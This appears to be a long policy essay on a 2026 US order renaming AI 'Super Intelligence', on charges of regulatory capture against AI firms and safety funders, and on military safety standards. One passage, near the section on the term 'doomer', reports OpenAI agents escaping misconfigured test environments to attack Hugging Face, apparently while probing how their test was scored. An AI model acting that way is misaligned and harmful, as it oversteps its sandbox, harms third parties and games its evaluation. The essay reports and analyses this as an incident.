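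This definition could matter more than the name. Suppose a law requires agencies to report every AI system they use to decide who receives a benefit. If Congress only replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", the law would cover the same systems as before. If Congress also limited the new term to the most advanced models, the law would no longer cover a simple program that scores applicants, and nobody would have had to argue openly for exempting it. A broader definition could extend the law to ordinary statistical software that nobody had thought of as AI.

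Arnold & Porter also note that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. Mondaq expects the administration to consider the laws that authorise AI research and NIST's work on standards. It says the package could also try to override state laws on AI, though the order does not mention them. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so even a proposal that arrived on time would be unlikely to pass.

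### Who uses the name

Agencies began to comply within weeks. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The Energy Department put "Super Intelligence" in the title of its October announcement of Genesis grants. By 20 October the State Department had extended the term beyond a single bureau. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that applied the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but kept the old wording in legal language and historical records.

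A new government body also has the name. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported on 4 October that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it and that Vance and Bessent would be members. Anews' *Trump calls users of term artificial intelligence the enemy* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and reports that the force will coordinate the government's approach to the technology. Trump had announced an "AI Force" the weekend before his UN speech, so the plan for the force came before the new name. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that security will come first, though several members have ordinary civilian duties.

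On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) noted that he named no consequences. The White House was still using "AI" that day, according to Scribner's *Trump* (2026), and the web page for its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order had a menu item called "Lead the World in AI". Stanciuc's *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) pointed out that the order binds only agencies and that the courts limit how far a government can press newspapers and companies over their language.

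Some executives adopted the name anyway. Elon Musk, standing beside Trump at a White House event, praised the benefits of "AI", then corrected himself with "SI, excuse me". Lidovky.cz's *Místo AI říkejte superinteligence, přikázal Trump. Opravovat se musel i Musk* reports that Trump patted him on the shoulder and thanked him. Musk reportedly said he would rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also started using the word. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the word in its title on the day of the order, but The Free Press Journal found no explicit agreement among technology companies to use it for AI in general. Meta had its own reasons for using the word, so it should not be counted among the companies that adopted the government's name.

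Even without any penalty, the order could still spread the name. Arnold & Porter advise companies to consider their wording in proposals and filings, because agencies will not acknowledge the old terms. A contractor bidding for a $20 million project will probably use the agency's terms, whatever its engineers say among themselves. Gamson's remark about "affirmative action" applies here, since people who keep using an older term eventually risk seeming ignorant, at least in offices where the new one is standard.

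### The claim about the SEC

On 28 November, the day the 60 days ran out, Trump turned to the private sector. He complained online that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and claimed that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. In a second post he criticised Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term*. The SEC regulates financial markets and what listed companies tell investors, but has no general authority over what a television presenter says.

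Atkins had already adopted the term. Bulusu (2026), in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*, reported on 10 November that Atkins saw an extraordinary opportunity in "super intelligence" to make markets more efficient. But his using the term in a speech did not require the SEC to use it, and neither the SEC nor the White House immediately explained what the agency would do.

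The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes how the SEC could push companies to adopt the term. The SEC could issue staff guidance or question companies whose filings use the old term. It also has authority to define terms and to tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, including a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could then sue, arguing that the government was compelling speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

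An SEC rule that treated "AI" as misleading and required "super intelligence" instead would confuse many investors. If a streaming company told them its film recommender was "super intelligence", it would be using the federal definition correctly, but many would think it had built something astonishing. The company would then need a footnote explaining that it meant what used to be called AI.

People with quite different politics objected to the claim, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* includes some of their objections. Billy Binion, a reporter for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compared the claim to the policing of language that conservatives dislike in progressives. The former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would disregard anything said by anyone who endorsed the phrase. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy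 in language’*, the term had by then failed to find acceptance.

### Two names for one dialogue

Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week as the UN speech, and Trump said Xi also preferred the new name. By 29 September the claim had become "He loves it." Xi had made no public comment on the name, and his interpreters kept using the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, according to Reporter.gr. Trump's complaint is also hard to translate, because the word for "artificial" in that term, *rengong*, means roughly "made by human work" and doesn't suggest that a thing is fake.

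After the visit, the two governments used different names for the talks. The US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. Its own statement the next day referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

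Diplomats can hold a meeting under two names, and the difference is unlikely to obstruct talks about accidents. It would matter more if either side wanted to limit the most advanced systems. Sanders had urged Trump to agree with Xi on a ban on superintelligence. Negotiators could no longer use that word for what they wanted to ban until they had agreed on a threshold, such as a measured ability to do AI research without human help. They would have needed a threshold anyway, so the new name mainly removes a convenient shorthand.

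### More than a cosmetic change?

The administration gives two reasons for the name. Trump's own is that "artificial" means fake. The word can mean fake, as in artificial leather, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. Scientists have used "artificial intelligence" for some 70 years, mostly in the second sense, but Trump is probably right that some people hear the first.

The order's other reason, according to Lidovky.cz, is that AI's abilities have far exceeded what people expected when the term came into use. The fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, says that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". That would be a reasonable argument for giving the newest systems their own name, but it does not justify applying that name to a film recommender, whose abilities have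 not exceeded expectations in this way.

Reporters also saw a political reason. The Korea Times described the change as an attempt to present AI more positively while people worried about its safety and about data centres. Trump also likes renaming things, and in August he had ordered officials to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". He could have had these motives and still sincerely disliked the word "artificial".

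The new name probably won't reassure anyone. In a Politico poll that September, 63% of Americans thought AI carried at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is the State Department replacing artificial intelligence with super intelligence?*. "Super" makes the technology sound more powerful, which may not comfort people who already think it is too powerful. Trump himself told a rally in October that the technology needed watching because it might become "too super", according to Kazpravda.kz's *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»*. A pollster could test the name's effect by asking half of a sample about "AI" and the other half about "super intelligence".

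A more serious criticism is that the name makes a race to superintelligence seem normal. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, objects that the word refers to AI so far beyond human ability that controlling it would be very difficult, if not impossible. If the government says that superintelligence already answers questions about passports, a warning against building it sounds confused or out of date. Trump's remark at the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" also becomes easier to accept, because the prize sounds like better versions of products people already use. Companies trying to build superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would benefit from that confusion, whether or not anyone intended it.

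People who think the change is cosmetic have good evidence for the near term. Arnold & Porter tell most companies that very little will change immediately. Trump spoke of AI as a race long before he renamed it, and he would have opposed the Sanders and Casar bill under any title. The order does not fund a data centre or cancel a safety test. If Congress does not change the statutory definition and a later president revokes the order, its main lasting effect may be a few years of government documents that are hard to search.

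The confusion harms safety advocates more than it harms companies, because advocates' proposals depend on distinguishing a future system from present ones. They can still use other terms to make that distinction. For example, the title of Sanders's press release uses "artificial superintelligence", a clumsy term that clearly excludes film recommenders.

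## Does safety language serve companies and funders?

Safety advocates lost a useful word to the White House in 2026, but some of their opponents think frightening language about AI had already influenced policy by then and benefited AI companies. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI a "real and mysterious creature" in a post on X, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" damaging start-ups.

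Sacks accused Anthropic of scaring legislators into passing laws that would burden its smaller competitors. His colleague Sriram Krishnan made a separate charge the same week. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports his complaint that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to bring in laws for the whole country. Krishnan linked it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety research.

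Clark called the attack on Anthropic "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, his chief executive responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), pointing to a $200 million defence agreement and the company's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. Amodei says Anthropic opposed only one amendment to the president's main spending bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic would prefer one federal standard, but it backed California's SB 53 because Congress was slow. That law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

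Most of the people who joined the quarrel had a stake in it. Sacks was a venture capitalist. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that had invested in the company. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks, runs a competitor.

### When a company's support for a rule is capture

A firm that makes smoke alarms profits from a law requiring them, but the law may still save lives. The firm's interest is a reason to check its claims about fires, but not proof that it has captured lawmakers.

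Whether the smoke-alarm law counts as regulatory capture depends on the definition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, nearly all successful lobbying is capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. Sacks's accusation is damaging only if both conditions hold, but he only asserted that they do.

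Sacks's version of the charge goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established companies may welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $3 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would lose 15% of it, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Sacks attacked it, would lose about 0.04%. With an exemption for smaller companies like the one in SB 53, the start-up would pay nothing and the smallest company covered would pay 0.6% of its revenue. Anthropic proposed that exemption, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to crush start-ups.

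SB 53 may still have suited Anthropic, which already published a safety protocol. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. This advantage is real but small, and the law also lets the public read other companies' protocols.

A dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to judge. Twenty-five companies published a letter supporting these models in July 2026, but Anthropic did not sign it. According to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*, critics accused Anthropic of quietly lobbying for restrictions that would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating a ban. Capital Brief reports that he wanted mandatory safety tests for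 "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

That rule would treat all developers alike on paper, but a tester might reasonably be stricter with an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it. Anthropic would gain from this because it sells access to closed models. But the fact that open models cannot be withdrawn is also the best safety argument for the rule, and a legislator who knew Anthropic's motives would still not know whether to vote for it.

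### What studies of industry influence found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, for a study that came partly out of the research organisation RAND. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

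| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Draw attention to some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, brief and socialise with policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whose work suits them | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |

These figures show what well-placed observers had noticed, not how much any channel changed a law. People are also more likely to mention something if they are shown it on a list. Still, the interviews give Sacks little support. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American policy, and most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training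 run costs a billion dollars. Another said companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because AI was not a commercial success, which it now is.

Most of the experts' examples of agenda-setting were arguments against regulation. Companies told policymakers that rules would mean losing the race with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. But some experts thought that companies' own safety protocols, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation" by showing legislators what a reasonable rule looks like.

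Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked at press coverage instead. They drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. What they call narrative capture was one of the two most common categories, and the dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. If this sample is typical, AI companies that want to influence a government usually argue that rules are harmful, and seldom that their products are dangerous. However, the count includes contentious interpretations of copyright and privacy law, which Wei and colleagues would not call capture unless they led to bad policy.

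A third possibility is that companies use safety work to argue that they need no new rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that techniques for privacy, fairness and safety also have an "ulterior function" as tools of legal influence. One technique they examine is federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' own devices. A company using it might tell a regulator that privacy law does not apply because the company never collected the data. The same technique may also protect people.

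### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good test of this third version of the charge. Trump and six executives signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

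The Accord describes four layers of protection. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which makes companies sign agreements that protect national security, read it more closely. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries his analysis. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers, and nobody can break a promise to believe something. The word "will" appears only at the end,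 where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The firmest commitment in the document is therefore to hold meetings with competitors. (Even that may be risky. Crowell & Moring mention that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.)

PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the Accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. The article contrasts the Accord with the European Central Bank's 31 October deadline for the largest eurozone banks to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

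Other critics focused on the wording. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, who called the Accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves. Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, pointed out that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or say how to measure them. The psychologist Gary Marcus summarised it as an agreement not to be regulated. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, and the text does say that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

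The Accord shows common signs of capture. The companies decide what their controls should achieve, choose the auditors and set the standards among themselves. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether they are good enough, so a company could pass with controls intended to do very little.

This does not prove that the companies wanted a weak agreement. Trump had his own reasons to prefer one. Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary "Self-Policing" Accord* (2026) reports that he praised self-regulation before the signing. Two signatories had also publicly asked for stronger rules. Amodei had called that month for regulation of every American frontier developer, with mandatory transparency and outside audits. OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework with severe-risk evaluations, audits and conditions on government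 purchasing.

A company gives up little by making requests like these if nobody can carry them out soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the obligations listed in OpenAI's blueprint form a sequence, in which the most important requirements depend on prerequisites the blueprint does not state. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

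The companies' next actions in Congress will be more informative. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would involve independent evaluators. Her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Marcus will have been right about the Accord's purpose if the signatories' lobbyists tell her that it makes these duties unnecessary, but too cynical if they support her audits, backed by penalties.

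### What state laws require

State laws already show what an enforceable version of the Accord's promises might look like.

| | White House Accord | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | State law | State law |
| Who is covered | Six signatories | Developers with revenue of $500 million or more | Large developers |
| Main requirement | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Published safety protocols | An independent audit every year |

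The Accord looks like the most demanding of the three except in legal force. The Illinois law requires an outside audit of whether a company follows its protocol, while SB 53, which Anthropic backed, only lets outsiders read the protocol. However, experts warned Wei and colleagues that AI auditors may depend too much on the companies they examine. According to Crowell & Moring, California's governor signed laws in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors, which may help.

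The comparison suggests that when a company says it favours regulation, its support for independent audits is much better evidence that it means this than its support for a rule requiring it to publish a document it has already written. Publication places almost no burden on the company, whereas an auditor whom it cannot dismiss may report that the document is inadequate, and the company could lose a product launch as a result.

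### One week in February

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Two days later the company defied the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stresses that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where they help with work such as intelligence analysis. But the company would not permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026),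 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, blacklisted the company hours before the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. Amodei told CBS that the uses it had refused would be "contrary to American values".

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that on 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute over that designation.

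The Pentagon dispute is hard to explain if Anthropic talks about safety only to get favours from the government. The company lost the goodwill of a very large customer and could not have known that a court would help. The refusal may have impressed its staff and other customers, but a company looking for easy publicity would probably have chosen a less powerful opponent.

The pledge limited Anthropic's own conduct, whereas the dispute was over what a customer may do with a finished model. Anthropic withdrew the pledge under competitive pressure. Its defenders can argue that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one takes the lead. Amodei's call in September for companies to coordinate their pace is consistent with that reasoning. Even so, people who trusted the pledge learned that Anthropic could withdraw it as soon as keeping it seemed to put the company at a disadvantage.

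If legislators model a rule on a company's voluntary protocol but require only that the company publish its protocol, the company can later weaken it and still comply with the law, even if it had no plan to do so when it wrote the protocol. The experts' worry about agenda-setting is therefore reasonable even if everyone at Anthropic was sincere.

Other companies have given up time and sales. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and in September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. These sacrifices show that safety is more than a slogan at OpenAI. But its agents had already attacked another company, and on the day of the Accord a legal non-profit sued it over the attack. Fear of lawsuits would also have given OpenAI reason to be this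 cautious. Nor do these decisions show whether it would accept a law that lets someone else decide when it must stop.

### The funders and their fellows

Critics had made a similar charge against funders two years before Krishnan did. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics feared that the fellows would direct Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as biased software. That December, Bordelon reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

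The money and the placements are documented, but their effect is disputed. Defenders of such fellowships can argue that the host office chooses its fellow, sets the work and may ignore the advice. Congress has few technical staff, and one expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that some government roles have no funding unless a third party provides it. Companies pay for such roles too. Another expert thought that technical staff made an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, the opposite of what critics of the fellowships expect.

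These answers address the suspicion that funders give orders, but funders can influence policy without giving any. Wei and colleagues describe how industry can support people who already agree with it "rather than paying them to change their view". A charity can do the same. If it funds 20 fellows who already worry about extinction and nobody funds 20 who worry about wrongful arrests, legislators will hear more about extinction, even if every fellow gives honest advice. Wei and colleagues' framework leaves this out, because it includes think tanks and academics as channels of capture only when the influence comes from industry. Readers who distrust Open Philanthropy may wonder whether the study's RAND connection influenced that omission.

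Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the two charges overlap a little. But a charity that pays for warnings about AI generally does not earn more when a law passes, and its funding is better described as an attempt to spread a belief than to make money. Whether the belief is true matters more than who paid to spread it, but legislators with little time will often judge a belief by who presents it.

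The industry spends heavily on the other side. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, companies and their associations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and the total number of AI lobbyists there had more than doubled in a year. One trade association spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would donate to candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided" regulation. The industry's money pays for far more people, though a fellow who works in a legislator's office for a year may hear things that a lobbyist doesn't.

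A researcher could test the charge against the fellowships by comparing the AI bills that members sponsored in the two years after their offices got a fellow with those sponsored by members whose offices did not. More offices may ask for a fellow than can have one, which would provide similar offices for the comparison. A large difference in favour of the funder's proposals would show influence. To show capture in the sense that Wei and colleagues use for industry, the researcher would also have to argue that the proposals were bad for the public. Contracts that required fellows to promote a position, or a selection process that rejected qualified applicants for holding other views, would be stronger evidence for the charge than any network diagram.

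### "Doomer" and the meaning of "alignment"

Opponents of the safety movement have their own labels, and the most common is "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. A column in The Dossier, a newsletter that has adopted the government's term "Super Intelligence", uses the label to frame the debate. It presents the problem as doomers dominating discussion in Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area, blames a delusion that software will become sentient, and proposes leaving safety to engineers.

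Its columnist also says that the movement's vocabulary contains hidden premises. "Alignment" sounds like ordinary software design, he writes, but it assumes that a model may develop its own objectives, as a sentient being would. "Risk" implies a machine that seeks human extinction. A legislator who accepts both words, he argues, will find it natural to give authority to a small circle of approved experts, under rules that protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition.

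The columnist is right that "alignment" has a premise, which is that a trained system may pursue something its developers did not intend. But a system doesn't have to be sentient to do this. A customer service program rewarded for closing complaints might learn to close them unanswered, and nobody would think it was sentient. The columnist dismisses the premise without discussing it by claiming that doomers believe in sentient software.

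His best evidence is that badly configured test environments let AI agents reach the internet in the incidents that newspapers described as escapes. This usefully corrects stories about machines longing for freedom. Bad configuration explains how OpenAI's agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why some 700 of them joined in attacking it. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored, which nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do. An engineer would want to repair the test environment and also find out why the agents behaved that way, and the second task is alignment research, whatever it is called.

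The complaint about "risk" is fairer. The word can cover both a stolen password and the end of humanity, and an advocate who means the second should say so. Campaigners who begin with jobs or children because extinction polls badly are the most open to this complaint. The Accord, which Trump signed, also uses the term "alignment", so people can evidently use the word without accepting a doomer's conclusions.

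The columnist advises legislators to ask who benefits from safety proposals, then praises the safety products of Palantir and Nvidia, two companies that would benefit from his own proposals. He concedes that many doomers are sincere and that engineers must test AI and sometimes restrict it, so he is closer to some doomers than the label suggests. "Doomer" covers people who disagree about nearly every policy question, including those who want to halt AI development, the testers at METR, and many employees of the companies building AI fastest.

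"Effective altruist" is a more accurate label, since it names a real movement with donors, and a legislator may reasonably want to know that a witness belongs to it. But applying either label to a witness doesn't refute their claims about what a model can do. Critics of the industry also use loaded labels. The study by Birhane and colleagues has "Big AI" in its title, which invites comparison with Big Tobacco before readers have seen any of the 249 cases.

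## How can one tell whether a safety label still has content?

Knowing who benefits from a safety label isn't enough to tell whether it still means anything. A useful starting point is a label with fixed content, such as the one in MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, which applies to everything from munitions to software.

### One hazard under the military's rules

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *System Safety* defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. No truck or aircraft is free of all such conditions, so engineers list a system's hazards, give each one a severity and a probability, and look up the combination in a matrix.

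| Chance over the life of one item (example figures) | Catastrophic: a death, or a loss of at least $10 million | Critical: permanent partial disability, or at least $1 million | Marginal: a lost work day, or at least $100,000 | Negligible: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
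| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a driverless supply truck might fail to notice a soldier behind it and reverse over her. She could die, so the severity is Catastrophic. The engineers expect one such death for every 500 trucks over their service lives. That is a chance of 0.002 per truck, which counts as Occasional, so the risk is High in the matrix.

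The standard ranks remedies from best to worst: a design without the hazard, a design change that makes the accident rarer or milder, a device that interrupts it, a warning device, and signs, training and protective clothing. Programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone when someone could die. The engineers add a sensor that stops the truck when anyone is behind it, and estimate that the chance of the accident falls to one in 20,000. The hazard's probability is now Remote, and its risk rating in the matrix is Serious.

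An official then has to accept the remaining risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a service's head of acquisition decides on High risks, an executive who oversees several programmes decides on Serious ones, and the programme manager decides on the rest. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the troops who will use the truck must also agree. The department has required this acceptance before exposing people or equipment to the hazard since March 2007, according to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association. The official may well accept, because a convoy without drivers keeps soldiers away from roadside bombs.

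The truck may still be unsafe in the everyday sense, because the standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept. But anyone with access to the file can see which hazard remains, how large the engineers thought it was and who signed for it.

### AI Now's charge

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced this kind of safety with a vaguer kind, making it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable systems. In the AI Now Institute's summary of the paper, Khlaaf says this puts "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability".

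Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of technological risk, gave engineers and society separate jobs. Engineers estimate how likely a technology is to hurt people, and society decides through its political institutions how much of that harm to tolerate. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He thought that letting experts do both jobs was a mark of an autocratic society.

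Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies have filled the gap with terms from safety engineering that they use in a different sense. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting, and the target is set before the case is made. For example, a shutdown valve at the third of four standard "integrity levels" may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and its safety case has to show that it meets this target. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind's framework for advanced models instead uses the safety case to produce the target. In other documents, companies promise to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a figure or defining a catastrophe.

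They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security the term means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects and responds to it, but in AI it usually means trying to get harmful output from a model. An officer who finds either term in a supplier's brochure may assume that the supplier has done more than it has.

The paper's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models for defence. According to the paper, the task force tested models' broad capabilities and did not start from established military practice. When it ended, the Pentagon set up a new unit for "rapid" experimentation.

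They also think the vaguer meaning made safety easier to mock. In Paris, Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and then called for "reliable power plants", whose reliability depends partly on safety engineering.

AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, had already published a piece in November 2023 arguing on behalf of safety engineers that the Bletchley summit looked increasingly like "safety washing".

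### Did AI safety push the older standards aside?

The complaint about vocabulary is convincing, but it is harder to show that the vocabulary displaced anything, because the military standard had a gap on AI before these companies published their frameworks. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, told a defence conference that the standard contained no guidance on AI. He quoted the cover letter of a draft revision from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking". The revision still lacked a finished index for rating how critical an AI component is. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) described Army aviation as still lacking detailed guidance.

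The Pentagon also kept asking for hazard analysis. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) instructs a programme's lead engineer to use MIL-STD-882E, and slides by DeLuca show that in 2024 a joint working group was responsible for updating the standard. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, records a new guidebook in February 2025 on testing AI-enabled systems.

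To demonstrate displacement, Khlaaf and Myers West would need to identify a programme whose managers skipped a hazard analysis because a company's red-team report seemed good enough. Their closest example is Task Force Lima. The pressure for rapid adoption also had other sources. The congressional commission that recommended racing to AGI set no safety condition, so its recommendation did not depend on a loose definition of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, whose writing they cite as an example of arms-race reasoning, later refused to allow his company's models in fully autonomous weapons.

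Khlaaf and Myers West are also too generous to the old thresholds, which they say came largely from broad democratic deliberation. That may be fair for civilian nuclear power, but another set of NDIA slides describes the military's figures as "Done by committee (like a camel)". The one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions world, and people chose it partly because it seemed unapproachable. According to a further NDIA presentation, programmes need not use numbers at all. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves report that Starr grouped military organisations with autocratic powers, because both put preserving the institution ahead of each person at risk. A military standard is therefore an odd example of democratic control, though it does illustrate clear responsibility well.

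### Can a hazard standard cover a general-purpose model?

The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* harm, so it doesn't cover a criminal who uses a chatbot to help design a pathogen. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse is an old problem and not a safety hazard in the engineering sense. That is a reasonable definition, but a government still needs someone to find out whether the chatbot can help. The capability tests that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise were designed largely for that purpose.

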